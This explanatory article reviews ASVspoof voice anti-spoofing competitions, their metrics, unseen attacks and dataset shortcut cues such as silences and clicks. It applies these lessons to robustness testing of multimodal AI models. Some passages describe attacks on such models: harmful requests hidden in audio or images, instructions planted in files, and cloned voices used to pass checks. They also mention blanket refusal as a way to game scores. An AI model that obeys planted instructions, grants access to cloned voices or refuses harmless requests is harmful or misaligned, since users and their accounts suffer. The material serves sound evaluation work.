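# What voice anti-spoofing competitions teach about testing the robustness of multimodal AI models

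## Voice spoofing, its detectors, and models that hear and see

Voice anti-spoofing technology distinguishes genuine human speech from speech that a machine has generated, altered or played back. It developed around automatic speaker verification, the software that banks and call centres use to check that callers are who they claim to be. Since 2015, a series of open competitions named ASVspoof has provided the field's common tests. Organisers release recordings, and research teams submit the scores that their detectors assign. The competitions have produced a decade of public evidence about how security benchmarks go wrong. This evidence has become relevant to large multimodal models, a newer kind of system in which a language model also accepts images, audio or both.

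### Verifying a speaker, and fooling the verifier

A customer first enrols by recording some speech, from which the verification system computes a voice profile. When a caller later claims to be that customer, the system compares the caller's speech with the profile and accepts the caller if the two are similar enough. This works fairly well against impostors who talk in their own voices. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports that the verifier used as the common reference in the latest competition had an error rate of about 5% on such impostors, and much higher rates when the impostors used spoofed speech.

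Spoofed speech is synthetic, converted or replayed speech that a system or listener may mistake for a real person talking. Genuine human speech is called bona fide speech. Text-to-speech systems turn written words into speech. Older ones could use only the voices of actors who had recorded for them, but most current research systems can imitate a new speaker from a small sample without retraining (King, 2025, *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*). *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few seconds of the victim's speech are enough and that public toolkits have removed the need for expertise.

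Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. One person says a sentence, and the software reproduces it in someone else's voice. In a replay attack, the attacker records the victim and plays the recording back. This requires no speech technology but can be very effective. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment in which recorded digits, strung together and played to a verifier, raised the share of impostors it accepted from 1% to 89% for male voices and from 5% to 100% for female voices.

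The competitions leave out a fourth possibility, human mimics. No large collection of mimicked speech exists, and a mimic is a live person producing natural speech, so a detector has no trace of a machine to find.

Attacks also differ in where they enter the system. In logical access, the attacker feeds a digital signal directly into the line, as in a fraudulent call to a telephone bank. In physical access, the sound travels through a room to a microphone that the defender controls, such as one on a warehouse door. Logical access has mostly involved text-to-speech and voice conversion, and physical access has mostly involved replay.

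### From a recording to a decision

A defender can make replay harder by asking for a random phrase, or by storing past recordings and looking for exact repeats. The competitions test a third defence, the countermeasure, which examines the sound itself and scores how likely it is to be bona fide. King describes all current designs as a feature extractor followed by a classifier. The extractor reduces the waveform to numbers that describe it, and the classifier reduces those to a single score. In the classical version that Sahidullah and colleagues set out, the designer fits one statistical model to natural speech and another to spoofed speech, and the score for a recording X is

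score(X) = log p(X | natural) − log p(X | spoofed).

A positive score means that the natural-speech model fits the recording better. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to set a threshold. The system then accepts recordings that score above it and rejects the rest.

Two errors are possible, and their names trip up newcomers. The field treats bona fide speech as the thing it is looking for, a convention it took from earlier speaker recognition evaluations. So a miss is a real person wrongly rejected, and a false alarm is a spoof wrongly accepted. (In most other security work, the alarm would go off for the attacker.)

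Suppose a countermeasure scores five bona fide recordings at 2.9, 2.1, 1.4, 0.8 and −0.6, and five spoofed ones at 1.1, −0.3, −1.2, −1.9 and −2.5. The error rates depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.0 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 1.2 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. At a threshold of zero, both rates here are 20%, and this shared value is the equal error rate, or EER. With real data the rates change in small steps and may never be exactly equal, so evaluators use the threshold at which they are closest. A lower EER means the detector separates the two classes better. A team can be scored on EER without choosing a threshold in advance, but a bank has to choose one, which is partly why the organisers eventually demoted the metric.

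### How a competition runs

Before 2015, researchers usually built a countermeasure knowing which attack it would face. In *ASVspoof 2015*, the evaluation plan for the first competition, Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2014) argued that this had probably made countermeasures look more effective than they were. Published systems were also hard to compare. King lists incomplete descriptions, closed code and proprietary data among the obstacles to rebuilding another team's countermeasure. A competition makes comparison possible without rebuilding them, because every team scores the same files.

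The organisers divide the recordings into three sets with different speakers in each. Teams train their detectors on the training set and tune them on the development set, using labels that mark each file as bona fide or spoofed. They receive the evaluation set without labels. In 2015 the training set held 3,750 bona fide and 12,625 spoofed recordings, the development set about 53,000 in all, and the evaluation set around 200,000. Five spoofing algorithms produced the spoofed speech in the training and development sets. The evaluation set included those five and others that the organisers did not disclose. Researchers call an attack "unseen" when the data used to build the defence contains no examples of its method.

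Teams had two weeks from the release of the evaluation files to return one score per file. The files had random names. Each score had to be based on that recording alone, so nobody could adjust a detector using the whole batch. The labels came out in June, almost four months after the deadline. In *ASVspoof 2019*, Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019) went further and withheld the description of the database until the evaluation was over, because in practice a defender never knows the nature of the attack beforehand.

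A team that can submit as often as it likes can still learn about the withheld labels from the results it gets back, so later editions limited feedback. According to the competition pages of ASVspoof (2024), each team got four submissions a day during a progress phase, scored on a subset of the files, and then a single submission scored on the rest.

Organisers also publish baselines, which are working detectors with open code that give newcomers a starting point and everyone a common comparison. They restrict training data too. Under a closed condition, teams may use only the data that the organisers specify, so that a better result reflects a better method rather than a bigger collection of speech. An open condition allows outside data and pre-trained models. The 2015 plan had a version of this split, though only closed-data entries counted for the ranking. By ASVspoof 5, the open condition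 needed more care, because the huge public collections used to train speech models may include recordings used to make the test. Wang and colleagues banned any overlap. They allowed models trained on LibriSpeech but not those trained on LibriLight, which includes some of the evaluation speakers.

The five editions so far have widened the attacks and the conditions around them.

| Edition | Attack types | What it added |
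|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Text-to-speech, voice conversion | First common database and rules; unseen attacks in the evaluation set |
| 2017 | Replay | Recordings replayed through many loudspeakers, devices and rooms |
| 2019 | Text-to-speech, voice conversion, replay | Separate logical and physical access tasks; neural speech synthesis; simulated rooms; a metric for the joint effect of countermeasure and verifier |
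| 2021 | Text-to-speech, voice conversion, replay | Telephone transmission and compression; replay in real rooms; a deepfake task with no verifier; hidden test subsets |
| 5 (2024) | Text-to-speech, voice conversion, adversarial attacks | Speech from almost 2,000 volunteers on their own equipment; attacks tuned against stand-in detectors; a neural audio codec; an official open condition |

An adversarial attack, in the last row, is spoofed speech with an extra processing step designed to mislead the detector, the verifier or both.

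The 2021 deepfake task reflects a change in who the victim is. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a fabricated recording posted online to ruin someone's reputation. Such a recording has to deceive listeners, since no speaker verification system is involved.

King warns that competitions have drawbacks too. Teams in public contests may concentrate on a few proven approaches, and a performance measure can spread through a field and stay in use long after it has stopped being useful.

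### How sound and images enter a language model

A language model processes a sequence of vectors, lists of numbers that each stand for a word or part of one. To make it accept a recording, engineers convert the recording into vectors of the same kind and add them to the sequence. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) describes the usual three parts of such a system. An encoder already trained on audio turns the sound into feature vectors, a projector reshapes these to fit the language model's input, and the language model processes them along with the text. In that paper's design, engineers train only the projector. The projector can be tiny. The one in *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026), which investigates what acoustic information is lost in this process, has about 18 million parameters, less than half a percent of the language model's size.

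The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen group, describes how a current model converts sound into tokens. The software resamples the sound to 16,000 measurements a second. It then computes a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The encoder condenses every sixteen columns into one vector, called an audio token, which covers about 160 milliseconds. A minute of speech therefore becomes 375 tokens. Google's Gemini models merge stereo recordings into a single channel and then represent each minute with 1,920 tokens, according to Google's developer documentation page *Audio understanding*.

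Images are processed in a similar way. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares. In *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), these are 16 pixels on a side, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels gives 1,024 squares. A projector again fits the resulting vectors to the language model. The small open model in the *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) replaces placeholder positions in the text sequence with the projected image or audio vectors.

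Most designs have separate encoders for sound and pictures, but *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* uses one shared encoder for both. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) feeds in audio twice, once as continuous vectors and once as symbols from a fixed inventory of 6,561. The security consequences of these variants are much the same. The language model cannot recover what the encoder discards, which may include the faint artefacts on which a countermeasure depends. A model that transcribes a cloned voice perfectly may therefore be unable to detect that it is a clone. The vectors' position in the sequence also does not establish whose words they carry. A command from the user and a command from a podcast that the user wants summarised arrive by the same channel, so the model has to have learned from training which of them to follow.

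Voice spoofing matters more when the model can act. Qwen3.5-Omni can search the web and call external functions without a person arranging each step. It can also clone a voice from a user-supplied sample, so the same product could both produce spoofed speech and receive it.

### Four meanings of robustness

"Robustness" covers at least four separate questions about such a model, and a good result on one says very little about the other three.

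Input can be degraded without an attacker, as when a caller is on a noisy street or a photograph has been compressed too many times. The tester then measures how many more mistakes the model makes than on clean input. ASVspoof 2021 did the same for countermeasures, with speech sent through telephone lines and codecs.

In other tests, the user is the attacker, and speaks a request or puts it into a picture because the model would decline it as typed text. The model fails the test if it complies.

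The user can also be the victim. A third party plants an instruction in an image or recording, and the user, unaware of it, asks the model to describe or summarise the file. The model fails if it follows the instruction, and the damage depends largely on which tools it can use.

Attackers can also imitate a trusted speaker. *AudioTrust* (2025), a set of tests for audio-language models, includes a scenario in which the system asks a user to repeat a pass phrase and an attacker answers with an AI clone of the legitimate user's voice. The model fails if it grants access.

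Only this last case is close to what ASVspoof has been testing. A harmful request or a planted instruction is dangerous because of its words, and the voice may be genuine. Even a perfect countermeasure would accept a dangerous request read aloud by a real person, and this would be correct, because its only job is to detect spoofed speech.

### One score against open-ended output

The largest obstacle to applying ASVspoof's lessons to multimodal models is that their outputs are harder to score. ASVspoof's organisers collected the bona fide recordings and arranged for the spoofed ones, so they know the right label for every file. A detector returns one number per file, and its error rates can be calculated from those numbers and the labels. A multimodal model returns a paragraph, a spoken reply or a string of actions, and a person or another model has to judge whether the attack succeeded.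 Both kinds of judge make mistakes. A label prepared in advance can't settle, for example, whether an attack succeeded when the reply opens with a refusal and then supplies half of what the attacker wanted.

After the judging, testers usually report an attack success rate, which needs careful reading because some divide by attempts and others by requests. If a tester tries 100 harmful requests ten times each and every request succeeds exactly once, the rate is 10% when divided by attempts and 100% when divided by requests.

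A model can also score perfectly against attacks by refusing everything, just as a countermeasure can stop every spoof by rejecting every caller. This is easy to detect in a countermeasure, because anyone can compute both error rates at any threshold from one set of scores. A multimodal model seldom has an adjustable threshold. The tester has to run a second set of requests, all harmless, and count how many the model refuses (false refusals). This yields one pair of rates for one configuration of the model, from which no EER can be computed. If one model resists more attacks while another refuses fewer harmless requests, these rates alone do not show which is better.

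## ASVspoof 2015: detectors meet attacks they were not trained on

The organisers of the first competition wanted to know whether a countermeasure trained on some attacks would also detect others. They recorded genuine speech from 106 people in the same semi-anechoic chamber and imitated their voices with ten algorithms. The training data included five known attacks (S1 to S5), while the other five (S6 to S10) were not disclosed. Twenty-eight teams from 16 countries requested the data, and 16 teams submitted results by the deadline.

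The ten attacks had much in common. In most of them, a model first predicted acoustic parameters such as pitch and spectrum, and a program called a vocoder then turned these into a waveform. *ASVspoof* (Wu, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2016) reports that eight of the ten used the same vocoder, STRAIGHT. These were S1 to S4 among the known attacks and S6 to S9 among the unknown ones. S3 and S4 were the same algorithm, given 20 sentences of the victim's speech in one case and 40 in the other.

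Only S10 did not use a vocoder. It was a unit selection system, which cuts recordings of the victim into short fragments and joins them into new sentences, so its output is real recorded speech apart from the joins. The organisers built it with MaryTTS, an open-source toolkit.

### One attack behind the gap

The organisers ranked the systems by the average of ten EERs, one for each attack. These are the results, in percent, for the four best systems and for the two that came eleventh and twelfth:

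| System | Known (S1–S5) | S6–S9 | S10 | All unknown (S6–S10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.408 | 0.394 | 8.490 | 2.013 |
| B | 0.008 | 0.009 | 19.571 | 3.922 |
| C | 0.058 | 0.098 | 24.601 | 4.998 |
| D | 0.003 | 0.003 | 26.142 | 5.231 |
| K | 0.210 | 0.195 | 43.638 | 8.883 |
| L | 0.412 | 7.310 | 35.890 | 13.026 |

System A had the lowest error of any system on unknown attacks, but it was still about five times as high as its error on known attacks. The whole gap comes from S10, one of the five unknown attacks. System A's error was 8.490 on S10 and averaged 0.394 on the other four, slightly lower than on the attacks it had trained on. The average over all five is (4 × 0.394 + 8.490) / 5 = 2.013, and S10 contributes 84% of it.

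System D had the lowest error in the competition on the known attacks and on S6 to S9, but it came fourth because of its error on S10. Although the ranking was supposed to reflect all ten attacks, the first seven places follow the order of the S10 errors exactly.

In their first paper on the results, Wu and colleagues reported that the lowest error on unknown attacks was 671 times the lowest error on known ones. The arithmetic is right, but the ratio compares system A's error on unknown attacks with system D's error on known ones, so it doesn't show how much worse any one detector did on unknown attacks.

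Some systems did worse on new attacks even when S10 is excluded. System L learned its features from raw speech, while most other teams designed theirs by hand. Its error rate rose from 0.4% on known attacks to 7.3% on S6 through S9. A new voice conversion method was enough to cause errors in that system, even with a familiar vocoder.

S10, the attack the countermeasures were weakest against, also did the most damage to the speaker verifier. For female speakers, the verifier's EER rose from 2.08% with ordinary impostors to 44.20% with S10. For male speakers, it rose from 2.30% to 51.17%, which is no better than chance.

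S10 was still detectable, though. When Wu and colleagues combined all 16 systems, using the evaluation labels to choose the weights, the error on S10 was about 5%. A later detector reduced it to 1.065%, and its average error across the ten attacks was 0.255%. It used a single classifier and a different representation of the sound, with finer frequency detail at low pitches and finer timing at high ones. Its training data still contained no S10, but by then the labels were public, and researchers could see which features worked on S10 before deciding what to publish. Other detectors in the same comparison still did badly on S10, including one with an error of 27.8% on it and no measurable error on any of the other nine attacks.

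### What an average hides

Suppose a countermeasure has an error of 0.5% on each of nine attacks and 10% on a tenth. Its published average would be (9 × 0.5 + 10) / 10 = 1.45%, which is a fair estimate if attackers pick a method at random. But an attacker who has tried all ten will use the tenth, and the error is then 10%, about seven times the published average.

The 2015 average also included attacks that no sensible attacker would choose. S2 merely tilts the spectrum of the attacker's voice towards the victim's. It raised the verifier's EER for female speakers only from 2.08% to 3.11%, yet it counted as much as S10 in the average. Wu and colleagues, who organised the challenge, wrote that fraudsters would probably concentrate on the most successful attacks, and that error rates for those might be more representative than the average.

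Averaging EERs also makes a detector look better than it is, because each EER uses the best threshold for that attack. A bank has to use one threshold for all attacks. When Wu and colleagues pooled the scores from all ten attacks and computed a single EER, the error rose by an average of 64.9% in relative terms.

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing how well biometric systems detect spoofing, deals with this by having testers report each type of attack separately. The standard calls a group of attacks made by the same method a species. For each species the tester computes the attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER:

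APCER(species) = accepted attacks of that species / all attacks of that species.

In ASVspoof's terms, this is a false alarm rate measured at the system's actual decision threshold. The tester reports it alongside the miss rate on bona fide users. When a summary is needed, the standard uses the highest APCER among species of comparable attack potential, not the mean. If the errors in the example above were APCERs, the summary figure would be 10%.

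"Attack potential" matters because the most successful attack may be out of reach for most criminals. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an analysis of that year's results, discusses where the competition fell short of formal security standards and lists what an assessor would need to know about an attack: how long it takes, how much expertise and equipment it requires, and how familiar the attacker must be with the system. By these criteria, S10 seems easy to carry out, since it needed a free toolkit and 40 sentences of the victim's speech.

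A maximum can only rise as testers add species, so a laboratory that tests more thoroughly will tend to report a worse number. It is also unreliable for small samples. If a system accepts none of 20 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence). This was not a concern for ASVspoof 2015, which had 18,400 recordings per attack, but a test with only a few dozen attempts per attack should give the counts.

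### Known, varied and unknown attacks in 2019

Wang and colleagues report that the 2019 edition's evaluation set for logical access had 13 attacks, two of which also appeared in the training data. The other 11 were "unknown" in the sense that they were new as complete algorithms, although they might use techniques similar to those in the training attacks.

Nautsch and colleagues divided those 11 further when they analysed the results. They called an attack "varied" if a training attack also used either its acoustic model or its waveform generator, and wholly unknown if both parts were new. The five best systems did about as well on wholly unknown attacks as on known ones, and sometimes better, while their results on varied attacks were inconsistent. Errors did not rise from known to varied to unknown, as one would expect.

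The organisers suggested that the wholly unknown attacks might leave traces much like those of the known ones, or that the varied attacks might be peculiar in some way. They thought the second explanation would mean that detectors were overfitting and that a slight change to a familiar attack might defeat them. But one varied attack, A17, accounts for much of the difference between the two groups, so the peculiarity may belong more to that attack than to varied attacks in general. A17, a voice conversion system that modifies the source waveform directly, was the hardest attack for every leading detector.

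The 2019 results use a metric that combines the errors of the countermeasure and the verifier. A value of 1 means the countermeasure is no better than accepting or rejecting everything.

| System | Cost, all attacks | Cost, A17 only |
|---|---|---|
| Winner (T05) | 0.069 | 0.442 |
| Second place (T45) | 0.110 | 0.778 |
| Organisers' baseline (B02) | 0.261 | 0.657 |
| Perfect countermeasure | 0.063 | 0.422 |

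The baseline, a fairly simple statistical model, had more than twice the overall detection cost of the second-placed system, but on A17 it beat every system in the top five except the winner. A buyer worried about A17 who chose by the overall ranking could easily have bought a detector that did worse on that attack than the baseline.

The last row of the table shows that the winner had almost nothing left to gain on A17, although its cost there is more than six times its overall cost. Even a perfect countermeasure would have a cost of 0.422 on A17, because the verifier makes errors of its own. The same row implies that A17 is a rather weak attack on the verifier. Replacing a perfect countermeasure with a useless one multiplies the cost by about 16 over all attacks (1 / 0.063), but by only 2.4 for A17 (1 / 0.422), so the verifier must already be rejecting most A17 attempts by itself.

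A17 therefore differs from S10, which got past both systems. The worst case has to be judged against the whole chain of systems that an attacker must defeat. A tester who looks only at the countermeasure may choose as the worst case an attack that rarely gets anyone into an account.

### An old synthesiser in ASVspoof 5

MaryTTS, which joins up recorded fragments of speech and was attack S10 in 2015, returned nine years later in ASVspoof 5 as attack A19, updated and with new voices. None of the 16 attacks in the evaluation set appeared in the training or development data, so entries that followed the closed rules had not been trained on any of them. Although A19 used older technology than many of the others, Wang and colleagues report that it was the hardest for the better half of the closed-condition entries. The easiest were A21 and A29, two recent systems that clone a voice from a short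 sample.

Under the open rules, where most leading teams used models pre-trained on huge collections of speech, A19 became one of the easiest attacks. The hardest was now A28, a pre-trained voice-cloning system called YourTTS that is available in a public toolkit. The test speech was the same under both sets of rules, so an attack's difficulty depends on the detector as well as the attack. Even the ranking of the top three closed-condition systems changed from one attack to another.

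The published results don't show whether pre-training solved the MaryTTS problem, because some teams may have trained on similar attacks. The rules banned overlap with the evaluation set's speakers and recordings, but not its attack methods. A team could therefore have trained on fragment-joining attacks from an older dataset, in which case A19 was no longer really unseen for that team.

### Unseen and difficult are different properties

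Detectors do not necessarily make many errors on an attack just because it was missing from their training data. S6 to S9 were unseen, but most of the leading teams detected them easily. S10 was both unseen and difficult, and the 2015 results don't show how much of the difficulty would have remained if teams had been given examples of it.

To find out, a tester has to train the same detector twice, once with examples of the attack and once without, and measure its error on that attack both times:

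error when unseen = error when seen + cost of novelty.

An ordinary test on unseen attacks measures only the left-hand side. Two attacks might each have an error of 12% when unseen, and the usual benchmark table would show them as identical. But with examples in the training data, the error might fall to 1% for the first and only 11% for the second. Developers would then need more data to handle the first attack, but a better detector for the second, or perhaps a defence that doesn't rely on the sound at all.

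What a tester should leave out of the training data depends on what the test is meant to measure. To measure a detector's error on attack methods it was trained on, the tester needs new speakers and new recordings but should keep the method in the training set. To measure how much the error rises when a method is new, the tester has to remove both the method and its close relatives. Removing S3 from the 2015 training data while leaving S4 would show very little, since they are the same algorithm. If the aim is to predict performance against a method that nobody has met before, which King calls a fundamental problem for the field, the people designing the detector must not know the method either.

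The nearest thing to this experiment is recent. Singh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Attacks Are Learned Equally in Speech Deepfake Detection*, trained three detectors on the 2019 data, which has four text-to-speech attacks (A1 to A4) and two voice conversion attacks. They then retrained the detectors with two of the text-to-speech attacks removed, trying each possible pair. These are the overall EERs on the evaluation set, in percent:

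| Removed from training | RawNet2 | AASIST | SLS-XLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| A1 and A2 | 4.64 | 3.22 | 1.25 |
| A1 and A3 | 4.66 | 2.12 | 1.01 |
| A2 and A3 | 4.61 | 2.77 | 1.52 |
| A2 and A4 | 6.44 | 8.74 | 0.52 |
| A3 and A4 | 10.48 | 10.24 | 0.56 |
| A1 and A4 | 23.98 | 18.36 | 17.81 |

Every pair removes the same number of recordings, so the number removed can't explain the last row. As a further check, Singh and colleagues kept all six attacks but halved the number of recordings from the text-to-speech attacks. The errors were then 5.45%, 3.22% and 0.70%.

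The paper concludes that A1 and A4 are "high-impact" attacks. Its table suggests, more specifically, that the two can partly substitute for each other. With A4 but not A1, all three detectors stay below 5%. With A1 but not A4, the two smaller detectors get worse, while SLS-XLSR, which is built on a large pre-trained speech model, is unaffected. All three collapse only when both attacks are missing.

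A plausible reason is how these attacks produce sound. A4 is another MaryTTS system that joins recorded fragments, and A1 generates its waveform with a neural network. The remaining text-to-speech attacks, A2 and A3, both use a conventional vocoder. Removing A1 and A4 therefore takes away two methods of making a waveform, whereas A2 and A3 are versions of the same method. Pre-training also does not seem to be enough by itself, since the pre-trained detector still went from 0.56% to 17.81%.

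Singh and colleagues describe the evaluation attacks as entirely unseen, but two of the 13 use methods that also appear in training, and one of those methods is A4. Removing A4 from training therefore makes a seen attack unseen, which may explain part of the increase in error in the last three rows. A breakdown by evaluation attack would show how much. As a remedy, Singh and colleagues tried training on the low-impact attacks first and adding A1 and A4 later. This left the 2019 error about the same and lowered errors on newer datasets.

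An outside tester can seldom run an experiment like this on a large multimodal model, because developers rarely publish the full list of attacks they used in safety training and the tester can't retrain the model. If a published attack fails, the model may resist the whole attack family, or it may have learned to refuse only that attack. Rewording the attack won't show which, for the same reason that S4 doesn't test whether a detector trained on S3 generalizes. The tester needs attacks that work by a different mechanism, and has to report the success rate for each family separately.

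## ASVspoof 2017 and 2019: recordings whose silences gave away the answer

If the way organisers prepare their files leaves a mark on only one class, a detector trained on those files will probably learn the mark. It can then do well on the benchmark without the ability that the test should measure. Such a mark is called a shortcut cue. Two consecutive editions of ASVspoof, in 2017 and 2019, contained shortcut cues, and in both they were mostly in the part of the recording before anyone spoke.

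### Digital silence in the replay data

The bona fide recordings in the 2017 replay competition came from RedDots, a collection of short pass-phrases that volunteers had recorded on their phones. Contributors made the spoofed recordings by playing those files back, usually through a loudspeaker, and recording them again. In *ASVspoof 2017 Version 2.0*, Delgado, Todisco and colleagues (2018) explain that some RedDots files contained stretches in which every sample was exactly zero. A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone never reproduce exact zeros, so replay turned them into small non-zero values. A run of zeros therefore meant that a file was bona fide. Researchers at three laboratories alerted the organisers, who released a corrected version 2.0 in February 2018.

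Correcting the data barely changed the EER of the organisers' baseline, which went from 24.8% to 23.4% in one training set-up and from 30.7% to 29.8% in another. Few test files contained the zeros, so they had little effect on the average error, but an attacker could add them to every file. In *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020) describe an earlier experiment in which 60 milliseconds of zeros fooled detectors of the same type as the baseline. They also mention a neural network whose developers had reported an EER of 0% on the original data. It used an attention mechanism, which let it concentrate on a small part of a recording.

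### Adding and removing cues

The correction was incomplete. Chettri and colleagues went through about 6,000 files of version 2.0 by hand, including the whole training set, and found large differences in how the two classes began:

| Near the start of the file (training set) | Bona fide | Spoofed |
|---|---|---|
| An abrupt click | 36.36% | 2.45% |
| More than 10 milliseconds of exact zeros | 19.11% | 0% |
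| A telephone keypad tone | 0% | 45.58% |

The tones were left over from making the spoofed files. Contributors had joined many bona fide recordings into one long file with a tone between them, replayed the whole file, and then cut it up at the tones. Speech also tended to start earlier in the spoofed files. In the training set, 69% of them had speech within the first 300 milliseconds, while 60% of the bona fide files had noise, music or silence there.

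A detector does not necessarily use an imbalance in the data. To test whether theirs did, Chettri and colleagues ran interventions in which they changed one thing in a file, kept the detector and its threshold fixed, and counted how many decisions changed. The table gives the results for two of their five detectors, a neural network adapted from the best system in the 2017 competition and a classical statistical model.

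| Intervention | Neural network | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the tone from spoofed files that the detector had rejected | 3 of 136 now accepted | 1 of 141 |
| Cut the click from bona fide files that it had accepted | 118 of 513 now rejected | 56 of 508 |
| Cut everything before and after the speech from bona fide files that it had accepted | 519 of 1,159 now rejected | 429 of 1,119 |
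| Add a click to spoofed files that it had rejected | 4,909 of 10,722 now accepted | 5,732 of 10,352 |

Nearly half of the spoofed training files had a tone, yet cutting it out barely changed the results. Chettri and colleagues suggest that replay leaves other traces that remain without the tone. That is plausible, but the detectors may have learned the tone as well and relied on the other traces once it was removed. Adding tones to bona fide files would show whether they had learned it.

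Removing a cue shows how far a detector's benchmark result depends on it, while adding the cue shows what an attacker could gain from it. The effect of adding it can be much larger. For the statistical model, cutting the click changed 11% of the decisions and adding one changed 55%.

To fix this, Chettri and colleagues removed everything before and after the speech and retrained the detectors. The neural network's EER on the evaluation set rose from 10.7% to 14.58%, which is probably closer to its real ability. The retrained network was also harder to fool, with an EER of 18.01% when a click was added to every trimmed test file, compared with 36.19% for the original. A smaller network gained little from the same retraining (22.6% against 20.96%). Trimming the ends also leaves any artefacts in the middle of an utterance.

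### The opening silence in the 2019 data

The 2019 logical access data had a similar fault with a different cause. Recordings of people have silence before the first word and after the last, but text-to-speech systems usually produce neither, partly because developers trim silence from the training speech. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues investigated the consequences with three kinds of experiment in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021).

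Researchers gave a small neural network a single number for each file, the length of its opening silence in seconds. Its EER on the evaluation set was 15.12%, where guessing would give 50%. The network had no access to the voice, so this result shows that the length of the opening silence helped predict the labels. A similar result from a detector that receives the full audio would be weaker evidence, because the detector might be using something else. The experiment doesn't show that any real detector relied on the silence.

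An LSTM, a network that processes sound in sequence, had an EER of 7.35% when it was trained and tested on untouched audio. Trimming the silence from only the test files raised its EER to 35.32%. Because the detector itself hadn't changed, it must have relied on the audio that was cut, or at least been disrupted by the cut. This test can't show whether the LSTM could have learned to work without silence if it had been trained on trimmed audio.

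Retraining without silence shows how well a detector can do on the speech alone, although the detector also loses any legitimate evidence that the silence contained. RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 competition, had an EER of 3.61% when trained on untouched audio and 15.50% when trained on trimmed audio. The EERs of three other detectors, including an LSTM, rose from 5.87–8.33% to 26–28%. The RawNet2 result is ambiguous because, as Elabid and Arar (2026) point out in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Müller and colleagues do not state whether they trimmed its test audio too.

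Trimming the test files added 28 points to the LSTM's error. A rough comparison of the two experiments shows that retraining on trimmed audio removed about 8 of those points and left the other 20.

Without silence, one of the retrained networks could still detect familiar attacks but did badly on new ones. Its EER was 0.68% on the development set, where the attacks were familiar, and 26.27% on the evaluation set, where most were new. With silence, the figures were 0.15% and 7.48%. Much of the network's apparent ability to generalize seems to have come from detecting the abrupt start of synthetic speech, which the new text-to-speech attacks also had.

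Elabid and Arar filled in the combination that most earlier studies had left out: training on trimmed audio and testing on untouched audio. They trained small classifiers on the layers of WavLM, a speech model pre-trained on 960 hours of recordings, and trimmed only the ends of each file. For the fifth layer, the best one on this data, these are the changes in EER relative to using untouched audio throughout, in percentage points:

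| | Tested on untouched audio | Tested on trimmed audio |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on untouched audio | 0 | +7.81 |
| Trained on trimmed audio | +3.72 | +3.84 |

The bottom row is nearly flat, so a classifier trained without the cue performs about the same whether or not the cue is present in testing. Retraining removed about half of the 7.81-point rise. That half came from relying on silence when other evidence was available, and the rest came from the loss of evidence. Trimming the training audio also helped on a separate collection of recordings of public figures, lowering the error at the sixth layer by about 4 points even with the silence left in the test files.

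### Duration and content

Müller and colleagues concede that silence can be legitimate evidence. Recorded silence contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesiser may imitate badly. They object only to the uneven duration of silence, and suggest distributing it evenly between the classes.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, separated the two by first using the share of each recording that is silent as a score by itself, then testing detectors with all silence removed, including the pauses between words. These are the EERs, in percent, for some of the 2019 attacks. AASIST is a neural network that works directly on the waveform.

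| Attack | Share of silence alone | AASIST, untouched audio | AASIST, silence removed in testing only | AASIST, silence removed in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A07 (text-to-speech) | 0.20 | 0.91 | 45.2 | 38.0 |
| A09 (text-to-speech) | 2.60 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| A10 (text-to-speech) | 0.39 | 1.24 | 51.3 | 45.6 |
| A17 (voice conversion) | 47.3 | 1.69 | 5.49 | 1.87 |
| A18 (voice conversion) | 46.3 | 4.56 | 9.18 | 4.78 |
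| All 13 attacks | 18.2 | 1.59 | 23.8 | 21.0 |

The duration of silences helps detect text-to-speech but is nearly useless against voice conversion, which keeps the pauses of the source recording. A10 was easy to detect by its lack of silence, and without that cue AASIST did little better than chance. A17, the hardest attack for the leading 2019 systems, was the second hardest for AASIST with silence present and the fourth easiest without it. The difficulty ranking therefore partly reflected how much silence each attack contained. Elabid and Arar also found that trimming silence raised the error on A10 by 17 to 24 points and slightly lowered it on A17. The silences in A09 also made it detectable, but AASIST could detect that attack well from the speech alone.

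To test the content of the silence separately from its duration, Zhang and colleagues masked the speech and left only the silence. A detector called SENet then had an equal error rate of 6.22% on A18, compared with 46.3% using duration alone. The content of the silence must account for most of that difference. Real pauses contain breaths and faint lip sounds, which voice conversion software tends to distort or lose.

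The content of the silence isn't always reliable evidence either. Zhang and colleagues replaced the silence with zeros, which keeps its timing but destroys its content. SENet's overall error rose from 1.14% to 3.44%, but another detector's, LCNN's, fell by a relative 31%, apparently because LCNN had memorised the silences of the training attacks. On the varied deepfake data from 2021, the same masking slightly improved all three detectors they tested.

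The case against using the duration of the opening silence is stronger, because it depends on whoever cut the file and an attacker can change it without effort. Imitating the breath and room noise of a real recording takes at least some work.

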